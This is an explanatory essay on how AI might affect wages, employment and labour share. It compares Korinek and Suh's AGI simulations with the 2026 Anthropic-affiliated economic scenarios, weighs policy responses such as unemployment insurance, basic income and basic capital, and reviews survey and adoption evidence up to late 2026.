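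The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* defends unemployment insurance as a flexible system that already exists in all 50 US states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes expanding it the priority in a middle scenario and reserves basic income and new taxes for unprecedented unemployment. But in Korinek and Suh's model, unemployment never rises. A worker whose pay had fallen by 64 percent would still have a job and so would get nothing from the insurance, and a government that waited for mass unemployment before introducing a basic income would never introduce one.

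Real labour markets would see some wage cuts and some job losses. Alex Imas, writing about a separate DeepMind paper, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. If so, policies that start automatically should respond to falling pay as well as to job losses. Wage insurance, which the Carnegie Endowment wants governments to pilot, would partly do this because it typically covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It would still miss people whose pay falls in the job they already have.

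The table sorts the main proposals by combining these arguments with the model's results.

| Measure | Business as usual | AGI scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on jobs, pay and AI use | Useful | Useful, and urgent if AGI is close |
| Unemployment insurance | Useful | Helps in the transition, but not with falling pay |
| Retraining | Useful | Pays off only until wages collapse |
| Negative income tax | Modest benefit at modest cost | Expands automatically |
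| Steering AI towards workers | At its most effective | Loses force as the labour share falls |
| Universal basic capital | Modest benefit | Large benefit if people get the assets early |
| Large basic income | Expensive and poorly targeted | One of the few ways to replace lost wages |
| Taxes on autonomous AI systems | Raise little | Could become a main source of revenue |

Better data and a negative income tax are the only proposals clearly justified in all three of Korinek's scenarios. Support that does not depend on having an employer is probably justified in all three as well, since people change jobs even under business as usual.

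Education is the hardest case because the usual advice reverses under AGI. More schooling has been the standard answer to technological change for decades, and it still would be under business as usual. But Korinek expects AGI to make most marketable skills obsolete and leave education with mainly civic value. A student who began a four-year degree at the start of the aggressive AGI scenario would graduate about a year after wages had collapsed.

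Basic capital has its own timing problem. Korinek lists rising stock prices among the signs that AGI is approaching, so a government that waited for clear evidence would have to buy shares for its citizens after prices had risen. To buy before then, it would have to act while business as usual still looked likely, and accept that the shares might turn out to be an ordinary investment.

All these proposals depend on governments being able to tax those who gain from AGI. Many developing countries cannot, because they compete through cheap labour and the companies that would replace it are abroad. A poor country could set up an excellent negative income tax but lack the revenue to fund it. Korinek points out that no institution exists to redistribute money between countries on anything like the necessary scale.

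## The 2026 scenarios and the evidence so far

In September 2026 Korinek and four co-authors published three new scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The average wage rises in all three, even the one they call "extreme". The scenarios stop at the start of 2030, when people still do most of the work, so this doesn't necessarily mark a retreat from the 2023 article.

The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI. Its estimates of how much work AI already affects are based partly on records of how people use Claude. Acemoglu, Autor and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

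### What changed since 2023

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of US workers. Robots do not improve quickly in any scenario, which is the main reason the authors stop at 2030. Unlike the older model, in which everyone stayed in work, the new one allows people to lose their jobs and spend months looking for new ones. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They name Korinek's 2023 scenario analysis among the benchmarks for the extreme case.

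Each scenario starts with assumptions about how much human work AI can affect and how often people use it for that work. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of human work by 2030 and people use it for 60 percent of that, or 30 percent of all human work. AI does 90 percent of this 30 percent alone. The scenarios also allow for new human tasks, which Korinek and Suh had ruled out. One new task appears for every two automated in the modest scenario and for every four in the substantial scenario, but none appear in the extreme scenario.

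The table gives the results for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to the no-AI path, the course the economy would have taken without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
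| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts US GDP in January 2030 at $33.6 trillion without AI and $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario.

The word "extreme" is misleading for readers of the 2023 article, because this scenario automates work at roughly the pace of the old baseline AGI scenario. Machines take over about 27 percent of human work by 2030, compared with about 30 percent in the baseline simulation if it had started in December 2023. Nothing in the 2026 paper corresponds to AGI in five years.

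### Why the average wage does not collapse

Automation is only partial in the new scenarios. In the older model, too, wages would still be well above the return on capital six years into the baseline AGI scenario and would collapse much later.

The other reason is the bottleneck effect from the older model, which raises pay for the work that AI cannot do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects can go ahead, and builders need more workers. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations ends up a third higher than it would have been without AI.

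The 9.7 percent rise in the average wage overstates how well workers do overall, however, because the average covers only people who still have a job. When the unemployed are counted as earning nothing, almost all of the gain disappears, and total labour income is only 0.5 percent above the no-AI path.

The averages also don't show a large transfer between workers. The total pay of cognitive occupations falls 31 percent below what it would be without AI, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount. An accountant who became an electrician would benefit, but such moves are slow in the model. The model also optimistically assumes that workers who do switch immediately earn the full wage of their new occupation, despite having no experience in it.

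Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and more than one argued that the authors may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. This last criticism matters most for the comparison with Korinek's earlier work, because physical tasks hold back research in the 2026 model. Automated research therefore raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030 in every scenario, and the explosive growth in some of his other papers cannot occur.

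### How fragile is the wage result?

The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply increases by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent below the no-AI path, although GDP is still 21 percent above it. If capital is available without limit at the usual return, the average wage ends up 30 percent above that path.

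This is a new form of the old race between automation and capital accumulation. The authors admit that their assumption is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

Cognitive workers' pay depends on a second assumption, the speed at which wages adjust. In the main results, half the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the market-clearing wage closes each year. The table shows the extreme scenario with faster and slower adjustment.

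| How wages adjust | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The top row is the closest to the 2024 model, in which wages are fully flexible. When that assumption is restored, something like a wage collapse returns for more than half the workforce, even though much human work remains. A government that tracked only wages could miss the damage in the bottom row entirely, and one that tracked only unemployment could miss the damage in the top row.

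### Smaller share, same income

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argued in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. In the extreme scenario, for example, workers receive 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI, which is about the same amount as 60 percent of the economy without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.6).

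The arithmetic is right, but the result is less reassuring if capital grows slowly. Workers then receive 41.2 percent of an economy 1.213 times as large as it would have been without AI. Their income equals 50 percent of the no-AI economy's output instead of 60 percent, so it is about 17 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

Cognitive workers lose even where total labour income holds up. Korinek and colleagues estimate that, in the extreme scenario, keeping these workers' income where it would have been without AI would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. This would cost about $4 trillion a year and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead, but the researchers note that such large transfers have never been made in response to technological change.

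Tabarrok thinks this makes the problem look too hard. Young people can train as nurses instead of accountants, and older accountants retire, so occupations can shrink without anyone losing a job. He concedes that this would not help much by 2030. He also suggests moving taxes from labour to consumption. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax moved saves them a dollar in labour tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, a net gain of 55 cents. But the tax cut would go to all workers, including those outside cognitive occupations whose pay had just risen by a third.

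His third point is that governments have expanded support quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, while the economy was contracting. This is a useful precedent for speed, but the extreme scenario would require more than three times as much support, and for longer.

Compensating workers is hardest when AI disrupts work but is only modestly productive. Korinek and colleagues also combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and slow-growing capital. In that case, GDP ends up only 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and protecting cognitive workers' income would use up 84 percent of the gain. The 2023 article's argument that growth makes compensation affordable therefore holds only if AI is very productive as well as disruptive.

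### What Americans expect

The authors also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

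The survey-based results are close to the substantial scenario partly because the authors used that scenario's values for the supply of capital, the speed of wage adjustment and the creation of new tasks, which the survey did not ask about. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation.

The median cognitive worker expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their own working hours. Answers about a general list of tasks implied 71 percent for knowledge work as a whole. Either people know things about their jobs that a list of tasks leaves out, or they find it easier to imagine AI replacing other people.

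### The four indicators in late 2026

Korinek advised governments to watch technological benchmarks, investment, adoption, and finally productivity and the labour market. Three years later, these indicators do not all point to the same scenario.

AI capabilities have advanced fastest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) noted that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the new scenarios, said at a Harvard event in September 2026 that the range of tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every four to seven months, according to Zhao Ying's (2026) Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn. The business-as-usual scenario is compatible with such progress only if there is an ample supply of harder tasks for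 people to move to.

Investment is harder to interpret because it both brings automation closer and protects wages. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues put the normal capital stock at 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital would be worth about $66 trillion. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take around $19 trillion a year, over half of today's US GDP. Cheaper computers would reduce the cost, but with so much investment required, the slow-capital version, in which the average wage falls, seems to deserve at least as much attention as the main result, although it too needs about $39 trillion.

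Business adoption of AI is growing steadily from a low base. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles US Census Bureau data, shows that the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The share is higher among large firms, with the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculating a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so part of the rise from 3.7 percent in September 2023 is due to the change in measurement.

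Other measures are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. But a business can pay for AI, or use it once in two weeks, and still use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

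AI has had little effect on productivity so far. Nine in ten of those executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. McCrory's explanation is that firms first have to reorganise their data and ways of working, which costs money before it brings any gain.

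A simpler explanation is that people still do very little work with AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of human work, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all human work. In the substantial scenario, AI makes this work about 40 percent more productive at that date. The paper's approximation gives an economy-wide gain of about 0.3 percent, which is too small to detect in national statistics.

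US unemployment was also low, at 4.1 percent around the time of the Harvard event. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

Young workers may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. It came mostly from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

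The authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups. This held even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

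Both findings could be true. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and becomes a sales assistant instead is not unemployed, but widens the first gap if sales work is less exposed. The ADP study also includes young people without degrees.

Pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has adjusted more than base pay, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed. If AI is responsible for the employment gap, the early harm looks more like the 2026 model, where wages fall slowly and some people cannot find work, than the 2024 model, where the entire adjustment happens through wages.

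### Three years into the aggressive scenario

In Korinek and Suh's aggressive AGI simulation, wages collapse after about three years. The simulation has no calendar start date. Counting from the article's publication in December 2023 would put the collapse at roughly now. Counting from Hinton's forecast in May 2023 would put it in spring 2026, and counting from the paper in March 2024 would put it in spring 2027.

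Nothing like it has happened. The difference is clearest in how much human work machines would have taken over by mid-2026, two and a half years after the article. These figures are approximate and rest on the two papers' assumptions.

| Path | Share of human work in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Business as usual, automated | 2.5% |
| Baseline AGI scenario, automated | 12.5% |
| Aggressive AGI scenario, automated | 50% |
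| Actual, affected by AI | 14% |
| Actual, done with AI | 1.4% |

Measured by actual use, the economy is behind even the business-as-usual scenario, although that simulation covers every kind of automation and the last row covers only AI. The 14 percent is close to the baseline AGI path, but the two are not equivalent, because AI often helps with tasks it cannot do alone. Korinek and colleagues also call the 14 percent conservative, because it gives only half weight to assistance and uses data from late 2025.

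Wages have not collapsed, which is strong evidence against the version of the aggressive AGI scenario in which machines take over a fixed share of work every year and firms adopt them immediately. Firms are adopting them slowly.

It is much weaker evidence against AGI by 2028. The article gives only the date when machines could do everything, and Korinek and Suh chose the steady decline in human tasks before that date for their simulation. AI could instead leave most jobs only partly automated until late, then fully automate many of them within a year or two. Firms might also need several more years to adopt what already works, and slow wage adjustment would delay the fall in pay further. None of this makes AGI by 2028 likely, and the calm so far is little evidence for a theory that predicts calm until the last moment.

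The next year should be more informative. Korinek and colleagues expect their scenarios to diverge almost entirely after 2027, but AI use would diverge earlier than wages or GDP. On the paths they assume, people would do about 2 percent of human work with AI by the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. A statistical agency could measure these shares, but not with a survey that only asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks.
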